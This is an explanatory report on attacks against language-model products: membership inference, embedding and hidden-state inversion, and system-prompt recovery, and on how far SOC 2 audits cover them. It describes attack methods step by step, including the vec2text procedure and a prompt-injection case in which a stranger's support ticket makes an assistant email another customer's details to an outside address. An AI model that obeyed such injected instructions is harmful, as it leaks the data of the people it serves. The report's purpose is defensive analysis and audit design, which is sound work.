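At each training step, the usual method computes separately how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together and adds random noise. The noise hides any one example's contribution, but it also hides some of what the model should learn, especially from rare cases. The loss is greatest with small datasets, because the noise is spread over fewer examples. Jebreel and Sánchez treat ε of 1 or less as meaningful protection, and say that the loss of accuracy and the extra computation have limited the method's use in practice.

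A company must also decide what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers each ticket separately and a patient wrote twenty, the ε for that patient can be twenty times as high. To protect patients, the company has to treat all of a patient's tickets as one record, which requires more noise for the same ε.

### Who should worry

A company that only calls an API has no training set of its own for anyone to test. Tests of single records pose little risk to developers of large pre-trained models, but the owner of a large archive may be able to show that a developer trained a model on it.

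The risk falls mainly on companies that fine-tune on customer records, and it is greatest when one tenant's customers all have something private in common. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) points out that hospitals often have few patients to train on, so their models memorize a lot. The support company could fine-tune on the shoe shop's tickets with ordinary precautions, but it would be safer to leave the clinic's tickets out of training. If it does train on them, it should keep the weights and token probabilities private and run these attacks itself before release. It has an advantage over any outsider because it knows which tickets were in the data.

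## Model inversion: recovering text from embeddings, internal states and outputs

In model inversion, an attacker tries to reconstruct a missing record, or an important missing part of one, from something a model produced, such as a prediction, an embedding, an internal state or a written answer. Membership inference, by contrast, requires a candidate record to test. Most of the inversion attacks that matter for products built on language models recover text that someone put into a model, not text it trained on, so they threaten even companies that do no training.

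### Drug doses and faces

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced model inversion by attacking a formula that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose depends partly on a patient's genes. An attacker who knows a patient's dose, age, height and similar details enters those details into the formula with each possible variant of a gene. The attacker then compares each result with the real dose, allows for how common each variant is, and picks the most probable one.

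This attack identified the variant up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for guessing without the formula. It did only about four percentage points better on the 2,644 patients whose records were used to fit the formula than on others, so most of what it revealed came from the general link between genes and doses. Differential privacy stopped the attack when ε was 1 or less. But in simulated clinical trials with ε up to 5, the less accurate doses it produced raised the risk of death and other serious harm by as much as 26% over ordinary fixed dosing.

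In the better-known example, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) reconstructed faces from facial-recognition models. Such a model takes a photo and returns a confidence score for each person it was trained to recognise. The attacker chooses a name and keeps adjusting the pixels of an image to raise that person's score, which produces a blurred portrait. Skilled participants used portraits from the simplest of three models to pick the right person out of a line-up nearly 95% of the time. *The Secret Revealer* later used public images to steer the search towards realistic faces, which improved identification by about 75%.

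The face attack recovers a typical input for a class, which invades privacy because each class is one person. A language model also scores every possible output, but its outputs are word fragments such as "refund", which aren't tied to one person. An attacker who searched for the text most likely to come before "refund" might get a typical complaint, but not a particular customer's ticket. The search is also harder because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted in small steps. Extraction works better for recovering a ticket that the model memorized.

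### How vec2text reads an embedding

Embeddings are a much easier target. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, assume that an attacker has copied an embedding *e* and can run the embedding model φ on any text. The attacker looks for the text whose own embedding is most similar to the copied one:

x̂ = argmax cos(φ(x), e)

The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. Nobody can try every possible text, so the attack, called vec2text, learns to make good guesses:

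1. The attacker computes the embeddings of several million ordinary texts. At 2023 prices, OpenAI charged about $35 to embed five million passages.
2. The attacker trains a language model on these pairs to write a text from its embedding. For the copied embedding, this model produces a first guess, which typically has about two-thirds of the right tokens.
3. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the copied embedding.
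4. A second model, the corrector, takes in both embeddings, the difference between them and the guess, and writes a better guess.
5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4. In a wider search, they follow several guesses at once and keep those whose embeddings are closest to the target.

The nearest conventional attack is cracking a stolen list of scrambled passwords, where the attacker also guesses a password, scrambles it and compares the result with the list. But a good scrambling function gives unrelated results for two passwords that differ by one letter, so a near miss doesn't help. An embedding model has to give similar texts similar embeddings, or search wouldn't work, so the attacker can use a near miss to improve the next guess.

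The table gives the share of texts that vec2text recovered exactly:

| Embedding model | Text length | First guess | After 50 corrections | After 50 corrections with the wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, an open model | 32 tokens | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | About 32 tokens | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | About 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

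Thirty-two tokens are about 24 words. Exact recovery was rare at 81 tokens, but the reconstructions still had about 84% of the right tokens.

Morris and colleagues also tested the attack on hospital notes that contained invented patient names, cutting each note to 32 tokens. The attack model, trained on Wikipedia, recovered only 26% of the notes exactly, but it recovered 89% of the full names, which would be the most damaging part for the hospital.

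### Later tests

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), Seputis, Li and colleagues repeated the experiments with the attack models that Morris and colleagues had released. They recovered 94% of the 32-token texts from GTR-base and 8.1% of the 81-token texts from OpenAI's model. They couldn't check the 60.9% figure because the attack model behind it was not public. When they substituted the attack model meant for longer texts, it recovered only 4.8% of the 32-token texts, so an attacker may need separate models for texts of different lengths.

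In a test on leaked passwords, which have little meaning for an embedding to capture, the attack still recovered 36% of the easy ones and 4% of the hard ones.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, reported results for newer commercial services. They trained vec2text for each embedding model and tested it on 800 texts of each kind, all between 60 and 80 characters long. These are the shares it recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters:

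| Kind of text | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | Mistral's mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General prompts | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts were requests to a chatbot, not patient records. Some used stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of", which an attack model could guess with little help from the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how much such guessing contributed to the 47.4%, so that figure may overstate the risk to the clinic's tickets.

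In another respect the figures may be too low, because the attack made at most five corrections and followed only one guess at a time. Morris and colleagues needed to make 50 corrections and follow several guesses at once to reach 92% on GTR-base. Training for each commercial service took about 60 hours on five graphics processors, which is within reach of a serious criminal group.

### What limits the attack

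All these tests used texts of 128 tokens or fewer, but a support ticket can be several times as long. An embedding has the same number of entries regardless of the text's length, so it has less room for each detail of a longer text. However, companies often split documents into shorter passages before embedding them, and an attacker may not need the exact words.

In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) tried to recover the content of a text instead. In their attack, ZSInvert, a language model generates text token by token, and a program keeps the versions whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding. The attacker doesn't have to train anything for each embedding model. When tested on the first 32 tokens of Enron emails, ZSInvert took about 30 seconds per email on one graphics processor.

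GPT-4 classified 82% to 92% of these reconstructions as leaking information about the original, depending on the embedding model. The test was lenient, since any information counted. But even one garbled reconstruction revealed the name of a county, that the writer was printing something, and their excitement about a picture making money. In a separate test, ZSInvert's reconstructions overlapped with the original text about as much at 128 tokens as at 16.

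Both attacks require the attacker to know which embedding model the company uses and to be able to run it. This is often easy, because many companies use public models or services. The length of the embeddings also narrows the choice, since text-embedding-3-small normally produces 1,536 numbers and mistral-embed 1,024. The support company's help articles are public, so the attacker could embed one with each likely model and look for a match among the stolen embeddings.

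An attacker's main obstacle is getting the embeddings. A shopper who writes to the assistant never receives one. A thief would need a backup, an administrator's account or a fault in the separation between tenants, while a company that hosts the database for the vendor already has the embeddings. If the database also contains the original passages, as many do, the thief can read those instead. Inversion matters when a company stores the text elsewhere and treats the embeddings as harmless, for example by copying them to a test server or keeping them after it deletes a ticket.

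### Internal states

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. Słowikowski and Majewski reconstructed text from the last layer's lists in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (July 2026). These lists are easier to invert than an embedding, which compresses the whole text into one list. Each token's list also depends only on that token and the ones before it, so an attacker who has the model's weights can recover the text from left to right.

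GPT-2, the model in the study, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. An attacker who recovered a ten-token text one token at a time, trying every token at each position, would need at most about 500,000 checks, compared with about 10^47 for trying every possible ten-token text.

Słowikowski and Majewski's method needs fewer checks. At each position, it starts with arbitrary numbers in place of the token and adjusts them until the model's state matches the leaked one. It then tests the real tokens closest to the result. With up to 2,000 candidates per position, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token texts exactly. With up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many adjustments, it recovered 97.5%. In a direct comparison on 100 texts, an earlier method recovered all of them and was much faster.

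The method recovered names and digits more reliably than common words such as "the" and "of", which accounted for most errors. The attacker can also tell when a reconstruction is wrong, because an incorrect token produces states that don't match the leaked ones.

The study covers only the smallest version of GPT-2 and very short texts. But Słowikowski and Majewski cite a proof that, under mild conditions, different texts always produce different last-layer states in models of this type. Larger models therefore also keep the information needed to recover the text, although recovering it would take more computation.

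Outsiders rarely see a model's internal states, but some deployments send them to another party. In split inference, a hospital's computer might run a model's first layers and send the resulting states to a provider that runs the rest. Other systems divide a model among computers with different owners, each passing its results to the next. A retrieval system may also store the states of documents to avoid recomputing them.

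In all these deployments, a company could truthfully say that it shares no text and still expose what the text said. If the model is public, any party can get the weights the attack requires. The study doesn't show how well the attack would work on states from earlier layers, which many split systems transmit. The attack doesn't add to the support company's risk from its model provider, which already receives the full text of every ticket.

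### Recovering a hidden system prompt

An attacker who sees only a product's answers can try to work out its system prompt. The direct way is to ask for it with a jailbreak or a prompt injection, since the whole prompt is in the context and the model can copy it. With inversion, the attacker instead infers the prompt from the model's answers to ordinary questions.

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small model that anyone can download. They collected its answers to eight questions under each of 15,000 known system prompts, then trained an encoder to turn each set of answers into numbers from which Llama itself could write out the prompt.

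The attack recovered only two of 500 new system prompts (0.4%) word for word, but its reconstructions scored 94.2 out of 100 when GPT-4o compared their meaning with that of the originals. Twelve requests designed to make the model reveal its prompt averaged 27.9. The system prompts were artificial, so the result may not carry over to the long, detailed prompts of real products.

This attack requires the model's weights, which rules it out for products built on closed models. An older method that trains a separate model on prompts and answers alone scored 79.2 in the same test, so keeping the weights secret is only a partial defence. Making the answers more random gave little protection in related tests.

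A company should assume that users can read its system prompt, just as web developers assume that users can read any code a site sends to the browser. Inversion would rarely recover a password from the prompt exactly, but after a successful injection the model might copy it out. The support company should keep passwords and access keys in the program that runs the tools, so that the model never reads them.

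Business rules can be sensitive too, and a paraphrase is enough to reveal them. If the system prompt includes a rule to offer a refund to anyone who complains twice, customers who learn the rule will complain twice to get the refund. The company can move that decision into code and give the assistant only the outcome for the current customer.

Model extraction has a similar name, but it aims to copy the model, not to recover data such as customers' text. The attacker sends many requests, then trains another model to imitate the answers or tries to calculate some of the original's weights. The closest conventional equivalent is copying a company's software. The developer may lose much of the commercial value of its training. A good copy can also help an attacker prepare other attacks, as shadow models do in membership inference.

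### Noise, pooling and encryption

The simplest defence for embeddings is to add a little random noise to each number before storing it. When Morris and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, search quality fell by about 2%, while vec2text's score for matching word sequences fell by 87%.

However, ZSInvert worked about as well at this noise level as at a tenth of it. At a noise level of 0.1, its reconstructions were much worse, but the embeddings were useless for search.

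The size of the noise relative to the embedding helps explain these results. For an embedding of 768 numbers with a length of 1, noise of 0.01 per number has a length of about 0.01 × √768, or 0.28, and the noisy embedding still has a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the original. At 0.1 per number, the noise is nearly three times as long as the embedding, and the similarity drops to about 0.34. Search and ZSInvert both depend on texts with similar meanings staying close together. Noise may hide exact wording, but if search still works, an attacker can probably recover the general meaning.

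Rounding the numbers in an embedding has a similar effect. Seputis and colleagues stored each number in eight bits, which left search quality almost unchanged and cut vec2text's scores by 24% to 68% on five datasets. However, they used attack models trained on unrounded embeddings, and a real attacker could train on rounded ones.

Pooling averages the lists of numbers that represent several neighbouring tokens, which obscures the details of individual tokens. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) combines pooling with noise to let users query a model without sending it readable text. The user's computer averages the lists in groups of four, adds noise and sends the result to a model trained to work with such input. In a test on invented patients, an inversion attack recovered 10% of symptoms and less than 1% of ages.

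Adding noise reduced average accuracy on medical and legal questions from 93% to 73% for the larger of two models. Larger groups gave more privacy but lower accuracy. The provider must also retrain its model to accept the altered input, and the server still produces its answers as ordinary text. Pooling with noise could suit a hospital that uses split inference, but the support company couldn't simply add it to its vector database.

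Encryption protects embeddings on a stolen disk, as it does tickets. But an ordinary vector database has to decrypt embeddings to compare them, so an intruder on the running system or a dishonest administrator can still copy them. Some cryptographic methods can compute on data without decrypting it, but Yoon and colleagues consider them too slow for running large language models in real time. Comparing embeddings is much simpler, so encrypted search may be more practical. A vendor that offers it should show that it is fast and accurate enough.

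Even with these defences, embeddings need to be guarded as carefully as text. The support company should apply the same tenant checks, access rights and logging to its vector database as to its tickets, and delete a ticket's embedding when it deletes the ticket. If another company hosts the database, the support company should vet that host as it would any supplier that holds customer text. Zhang and colleagues advise treating any leak of embeddings as a leak of the underlying documents. So if someone steals only the clinic's embeddings, the support company should still assume that patients' names and complaints are exposed, and tell the clinic.

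## What a SOC 2 report tests and where these attacks fall outside it

The clinic can't inspect the support company's vector database or read its assistant's code, so it will probably ask for a SOC 2 report before it signs a contract. The support company has considerable influence over what the auditor examines, and therefore over how much the clinic can learn from the report about the attacks described so far.

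### Who decides what the report covers

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, and only licensed accountants can issue them. The reports date from 2011, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, and have become one of the most popular examinations of their type.

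The support company's managers first describe the system: the service, the software and servers that run it, the people involved and the data. They also list their controls, such as "a manager approves every new staff account". The auditor then applies the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria and gives an opinion on whether the controls provide "reasonable assurance" that the company meets its commitments to customers.

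AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) defines those commitments as declarations that the company's management makes to customers, usually in contracts, service agreements or public statements. If the support company promises that no tenant can read another's tickets, the auditor has to look at the controls behind that promise, but if the company says nothing about what the assistant may do with a stranger's email, the auditor has no specific promise to test.

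Managers also decide which parts of the product the report covers. They might include the web application and the ticket database but leave out the assistant because it is an optional feature. The clinic would then receive an accurate report on only part of the product it uses. The report can also name the model provider as a supplier but exclude the provider's controls, in which case the clinic needs the provider's report too.

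A Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the controls. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, and describes the auditor's tests and results. QuesTek's *2026 SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2026), for example, covers the year ending February 28, 2026.

The criteria fall into five categories:

- Security: the company protects information and systems against unauthorized access, disclosure and damage.
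- Availability: the system is there when customers need it.
- Processing integrity: the system processes data completely, accurately, on time and only as authorized.
- Confidentiality: the company protects information designated as confidential until it disposes of it.
- Privacy: the company handles personal information in line with its privacy objectives.

Every report uses the common criteria, numbered CC1 to CC9. These are also the complete criteria for security, so every report in effect covers security, and the company chooses which of the other four categories to add. QuesTek's report covers only security. Such a report need not examine whether the support company deletes the clinic's old tickets, because the specific criteria on disposing of customer data belong to confidentiality and privacy.

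Under each criterion, the AICPA lists points of focus, which describe what a good control might deal with. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that the company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion. The auditor doesn't have to assess whether the company addresses each point of focus.

The current edition is AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus – 2022)*. The 2022 revision changed the points of focus but not the criteria, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), which was published four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

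### An injection that passes every check

Suppose the support company hasn't yet restricted which records the assistant can search or whom it can email. A stranger's ticket tells the assistant to look up another of the shoe shop's customers and send that customer's details to an outside address. The company has good conventional controls, and each one works:

1. The mail server scans the ticket for malicious software and finds none, because the ticket contains only ordinary sentences (CC6.6 on outside threats and CC6.8 on malicious software).
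2. The assistant's program logs in to the customer database with valid credentials (CC6.1 on access).
3. The database checks the assistant's role, which permits it to read the shop's customer records (CC6.3 on roles).
4. The email program, which the company has approved, sends the message over an encrypted connection (CC6.7 on the movement of data).
5. The logs record one search and one email. Monitoring software raises no alarm, because the assistant did the same thing hundreds of times that day (CC7.2 on anomalies).

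If the auditor picked this ticket for testing, they would find no failed control in the records. The database confirmed that the assistant had the required permissions. No program checked the stranger's permissions, because the stranger never logged in.

### What a stricter auditor could ask

An auditor who understood the attack could use the same criteria to object to the design. Under CC6.3, companies should consider "least privilege", the principle that an account should have only the access it needs. An assistant answering one customer's ticket doesn't need every customer's records. EY reports that the 2022 points of focus encourage companies to consider system and service accounts as well as employee accounts, and the assistant probably uses a system or service account. If the company restricted the search to the sender's records, the attack would fail at step 3.

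CC6.7 limits the transmission of information to authorized "users and processes". The company could argue that its email program is an authorized process, but the criterion also mentions external users, so an auditor could reasonably ask how the company knows that the recipient is entitled to the data. The check of the recipient's address against the one on the ticket would then be a natural control.

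Companies usually show firewalls and intrusion detection to meet CC6.6. One of the criterion's points of focus is restricting what people can do through a communication channel, so an auditor could ask why an email from a stranger can start a database search.

CC6.8 is a poor fit for injected text because the text isn't software. It is more useful when an injection changes files, as when a web page made Amazon's Kiro rewrite its own settings, because companies can detect unauthorized configuration changes. A malware scanner would probably miss a poisoned model like the one Semgrep's researchers made, but a company could still require approval before anyone installs a downloaded model.

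CC7.1 covers newly discovered vulnerabilities and risky changes to configurations. A vulnerability scanner compares installed software with a list of known flaws. It can find an outdated connector, but the list has no entry for a model that sometimes follows instructions in tickets. The configuration requirement could help with approved connectors that later gain new tools, if the company monitors its list of tools.

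CC7.2 covers detecting unusual activity. It could help the company catch an assistant that looks up nine hundred customers in a night, but an attacker who steals one record a day would be much harder to notice.

Under CC8.1, the company must authorize, test and approve changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures. That is broad enough to include a new system prompt, a different model or another round of fine-tuning. But the criterion doesn't specify the tests, so the company could ask the new version ten harmless questions, record the answers and have a manager approve the change.

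C1.2, in the confidentiality category, requires the company to dispose of confidential information in line with its objectives. The usual evidence is a record that the database deleted expired tickets. Embeddings of those tickets, and anything the model memorized from them, may survive that deletion. "Confidential information" could cover both, but C1.2 doesn't mention either, and an auditor who sees a list of deleted rows may not ask about embeddings or the model.

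Processing integrity is the SOC 2 category that comes closest to describing prompt injection. AICPA says it includes freedom from "unauthorized or inadvertent manipulation", and a point of focus under PI1.4 is that companies distribute output only to the intended parties. An auditor could apply the category to a leaked address. They could also apply it to a false refund policy sent to the right customer, which no access control would catch. But Schellman's *How to Incorporate AI Controls into Your SOC 2 Examination* (2024) calls it one of the rarest categories in SOC 2 reports, because companies have generally considered it relevant only to processing transactions such as payroll, tax returns and insurance claims.

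### The five attacks compared

The table matches each attack with the closest criteria. CC9.2 covers suppliers, and P4.1 and P4.3 are privacy criteria on the use and disposal of personal information.

| Attack | Nearest criteria | What conventional evidence shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | CC6.3, CC6.6, CC6.7, PI1.3, PI1.4 | The assistant has an approved role, and the company encrypts and logs its email | Whether a stranger's text can make the assistant misuse that role |
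| Jailbreaks | CC7.2, CC9.2 | The company monitors for unusual activity and has vetted the model provider | Whether a user with a valid account can get forbidden answers |
| Training-data leakage | CC8.1, C1.2, P4.1, P4.3 | A manager approved the fine-tuning, and the database deletes old tickets on time | Whether the model can still output a deleted ticket |
| Membership inference | CC6.1, P4.1 | Only a few engineers can reach the weights and training tickets | Whether the model's responses reveal which tickets it trained on |
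| Model inversion | CC6.1, CC6.7, C1.2 | Access rules and encryption protect the stored tickets | Whether embeddings, including copies on test servers, get the same protection |

Of these attacks, SOC 2 addresses embedding inversion best. An attacker has to steal the embeddings first, and ordinary access controls can prevent that if the company applies them to the vector database. SOC 2 is least useful against membership inference, because an attacker may need only the answers and probabilities that the service normally returns, and the criteria don't require a company to measure what those responses reveal.

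The privacy category protects against training-data leakage and membership inference in a different way, by limiting what data a company can train on. P4.1 restricts the use of personal information to the purposes in the company's privacy objectives. If the clinic's patients gave their details to book appointments, an auditor could ask what entitled the support company to fine-tune a model on them. A company that can't answer would have to leave those tickets out of training, which prevents both attacks. But this works only if the company chose to include privacy in the report.

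### Do the criteria miss these attacks?

Some auditors think the existing criteria are broad enough to include AI controls. Schellman, a firm that performs SOC 2 examinations, acknowledges that the AICPA didn't design the criteria to cover all the risks specific to AI. But it recommends adding AI controls under them: access controls under CC6, monitoring for abuse under CC4 and the processing integrity criteria, development controls under CC8.1, and checks on AI suppliers under CC9.2.

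Baker Tilly, a large accounting firm, takes a similar view and makes more use of processing integrity. Its suggestions include using only approved training data, testing models for error rates before deployment, recording every version and monitoring for malicious training data. It points out that the criteria describe outcomes rather than how to achieve them, so companies can add new controls without waiting for new criteria.

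Although both firms sell these examinations, the text supports their reading. The criteria don't mention SQL injection either, but few people would conclude that SOC 2 ignores it. CC3.2 requires a company to identify and analyse risks to its objectives, and CC3.4 requires it to assess changes that could significantly affect its controls, with new technology given as one example. If the support company connected an agent to its mailbox and left prompt injection out of its risk assessment, an auditor would have good grounds to object.

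This argument is weaker for prompt injection than for SQL injection. Engineers know how to prevent SQL injection, and an auditor can recognise a company that hasn't done so. Prompt injection has no equally settled remedy, and there is no agreed standard for how low its success rate should be. The points of focus under CC3.2 let a company decide whether to accept, avoid, reduce or share a risk, so the support company could record prompt injection as a risk, accept it and do little more.

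Suppose one vendor checks every recipient's address in code and hires people to attack each new version of its assistant, while its competitor relies on a sentence in the system prompt. Auditors could give both a favourable opinion. The clinic could tell them apart only by reading the system description and the list of controls, where the first vendor's additional work should appear.

SOC 2 can therefore cover these attacks. It permits controls against them and requires a risk assessment that ought to lead to some, but it doesn't require any particular control. Neither Schellman nor Baker Tilly gives figures for how many reports include AI controls. Schellman lists safety, which includes much of the harm that jailbreaks can cause, among the areas that the SOC 2 categories don't necessarily cover.

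A company can commission a SOC 2+ report, in which auditors also test controls from another framework. The audit firm Schellman offers one that covers the 38 controls in an annex to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

### Retrieval that ignores permissions

Ordinary controls work well against one common danger in language-model products. Suppose the clinic gives the assistant its staff handbook, appointment rules and a payroll file. The program that prepares these documents for retrieval has to be able to read all of them. If the search later returns the closest passages regardless of who is asking, a receptionist who asks about holiday pay may get an answer that includes a colleague's salary, even though the receptionist isn't allowed to open the payroll file directly.

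In this leak, the search code gave the model a passage that this user wasn't allowed to read, and the model used it. This is a conventional access-control failure, not an attack on the model, and it falls directly under CC6.1 and CC6.3.

To keep users from seeing passages they aren't allowed to read, the company labels each stored passage with its tenant and the roles that may read it, and the search code returns only passages that match the current user. This filtering has to happen before passages enter the model's context, because telling the model not to reveal salaries wouldn't reliably stop it.

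A filter can also rely on outdated labels. If the clinic moves a document to a restricted folder, the copy in the vector database may keep its old label until the company updates it. Similarly, a cache can leak restricted information if it saves an answer given to a manager and reuses it when the receptionist asks the same question.

An auditor can test all this without knowing much about language models:

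1. The auditor creates two test users with different permissions.
2. The auditor puts an unusual phrase in a document that only the first user can open.
3. The auditor searches for the phrase as the second user and inspects the passages that the search returns.
4. The auditor removes the first user's access and repeats the search as that user.

The auditor should inspect the retrieved passages rather than the assistant's answer, because the model might include the phrase in one answer and omit it from the next. The filter behaves the same way each time, so one test for each kind of permission is good evidence for the whole period, as long as the company's change records show that nobody altered the filter.

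Permission checks also limit what an injected instruction can reach, but they don't prevent injection, as the SearchLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot showed.

SOC 2 also directly addresses the weaknesses that Cathedral exploited at Anthropic. CC9.2 covers supplier risk, and CC6.3 covers how much access each connected application should have. A company that takes these criteria seriously is safer from the breaches that affect every SaaS business, including those selling AI.

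### Why a control that ran may still have failed

An auditor often tests how a control operated by taking a sample. Suppose the support company installs a classifier to detect injections and lists the control as "the classifier screens every incoming ticket". The auditor picks 40 tickets at random from the year, finds a record of the classifier's score for each one, and reports no exceptions.

If the classifier had skipped a share *s* of all tickets, the chance of finding no skipped tickets in the sample would be (1 − *s*)^40. This falls below 5% when *s* is more than about 7.2%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the classifier screened at least 92.8% of tickets.

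The clinic needs to know something else, which is how likely the classifier is to stop an attack:

P(attack stopped) = P(classifier runs) × P(it blocks the attack, given that it runs)

The sample provides evidence only about how often the control ran. A control can run every time and still miss most attacks. PIGuard let through 71% of attacks in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, but if it had screened every ticket, an auditor would find no exceptions.

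The sample is also unlikely to contain an attack. If one ticket in 10,000 is malicious, a random sample of 40 has about a 0.4% chance of including one.

This way of testing suits conventional controls because they usually work when they run. A correctly written permission check blocks a forbidden request whenever it runs, so evidence that it ran is also evidence that it protected the data. A classifier or a trained refusal can run and still let an attack through, so evidence that it ran doesn't establish that the data was protected.

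Besides checking records, auditors judge whether each control is suitably designed, and a good auditor might doubt that one classifier is enough. But the criteria don't specify an acceptable failure rate or how skilled an attacker the company should prepare for, so two auditors could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same classifier.

Penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a system, could help fill the gap. The AICPA mentions it in a point of focus under CC4.1 as one way for a company to evaluate its controls. But a company can have testers examine its website without testing its AI assistant. EY's *AI vulnerability discovery is reshaping SOC reporting* warns that a vague statement such as "annual penetration testing is performed with findings remediated" may no longer be enough. EY is concerned that AI helps attackers find flaws in conventional software, but the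 criticism applies equally to tests of AI products.

The number of attempts also matters. If testers try 50 injections and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

The support company could write a more informative control. For example, it could require testers who know the assistant's defences to attempt 1,000 attacks on each tool before every release, and postpone the release if more than a set number succeed. The auditor could then choose several releases, inspect the test results and check whether the company followed its rule. The clinic would learn the failure rate from the report, as well as that the test took place. The existing criteria allow this, but a company has little reason to volunteer it if customers accept a report without it.

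### Fast reports from templates

The argument that SOC 2 leaves room for AI controls relies on auditors using their judgement. In 2026, leading members of the profession warned that some reports showed little judgement. Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that collect evidence for SOC 2 examinations, and some promise results within weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors can't sign reports because they aren't accounting firms, so they work with networks of accountants, often at smaller firms and sometimes with operations overseas. Some of their marketing alludes to thousands of reports a year.

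Sean Linton, who chairs AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, told the Journal of Accountancy that speed may reduce quality and objectivity. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, described reports from some providers that were identical apart from the client's logo, and said, "You just know it's a template." The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. Linton agrees that the tools can be useful, since they can collect evidence directly from a client's systems and replace dozens of screenshots.

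The critics quoted work for firms that compete with the cheaper reports, and they don't say what share of reports is poor. But AICPA took the problem seriously enough to change its guidance for peer review, in which accountants inspect a selection of the examinations done by another firm. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, AICPA told reviewers in May 2026 that looking at a single SOC 2 examination is often not enough. If a firm's deadlines look unrealistic, reviewers may compare about five examinations led by different partners.

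If the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across clients because the firm didn't respond to each client's risks, the examinations are "nonconforming", meaning they materially fail to meet professional standards. AICPA staff planned to start contacting the leaders of scheduled reviews on June 1 to offer guidance.

Templates are especially unsuitable for AI products. A risk assessment written for a payroll website won't cover the risk that a stranger's ticket could control an email tool, and a copied list of tests won't include searching for passages the user shouldn't see. The clinic should suspect a template if the system description in the support company's report never mentions the assistant, or if the auditor relied mostly on asking staff whether they followed the rules.

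### AICPA's proposals for AI

In late October 2026, AICPA published a draft of new Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2, with points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, training data, AI-generated outputs and automated decisions. The draft was not final as of early December, and the public can comment until January 15, 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). If AICPA approves the new criteria, they will apply to examinations that start on or after December 31, 2027, although companies may adopt them earlier. Since a Type 2 report often covers a full year, many buyers may not receive one under the new criteria until 2029.

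The draft would make prompt injection harder to overlook, because "prompt manipulation" would appear in the document that companies and auditors work from. But if points of focus keep their current status, auditors still won't have to assess each one. Umesh's summary doesn't mention any required success rate for attacks. It also doesn't name model inversion or membership inference, though the points about training data could lead an auditor to ask about membership inference.

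The draft would also reorganize the criteria, remove some and add requirements in areas that need more attention. KPMG expects the new criteria to be designed specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports, whereas the present ones also serve other kinds of examination. A SOC 3 report is shorter than a SOC 2 report and leaves out the details of the auditor's tests.

CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reports that a separate proposal followed in November, to update the criteria managers use to describe their systems. This could matter just as much to the clinic, because if the new criteria required managers to disclose where their product uses a language model and which data it can reach, the support company would find it harder to leave the assistant out of its report.

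AICPA is also developing a certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) says the partners present it as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of such systems. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). The certification is being piloted, and Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. By pairing SOC 2 with a second standard, AICPA has in effect accepted Schellman's point that the current criteria don't fully cover AI.

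## Security standards and evidence specific to AI

Several schemes that a vendor might mention to the clinic deal only with AI, including AIUC-1, the standard that AICPA is pairing with SOC 2. Some cover how a company manages AI, and others cover which controls it has. Neither kind measures how often attacks succeed, so a company can pass even if a stranger's ticket could still make its assistant email out a patient's details.

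| Scheme | Publisher | What it examines | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The international standards bodies ISO and IEC | Management process | Certification bodies |
| AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry non-profit | Presence of controls | The vendor itself at Level 1, an outside assessor at Level 2 |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI, a European standards body | Controls, with some duties to test | Up to the vendor and its customers |
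| Control overlays | NIST, the US standards institute | Presence of controls | Nobody yet, because NIST is still drafting them |
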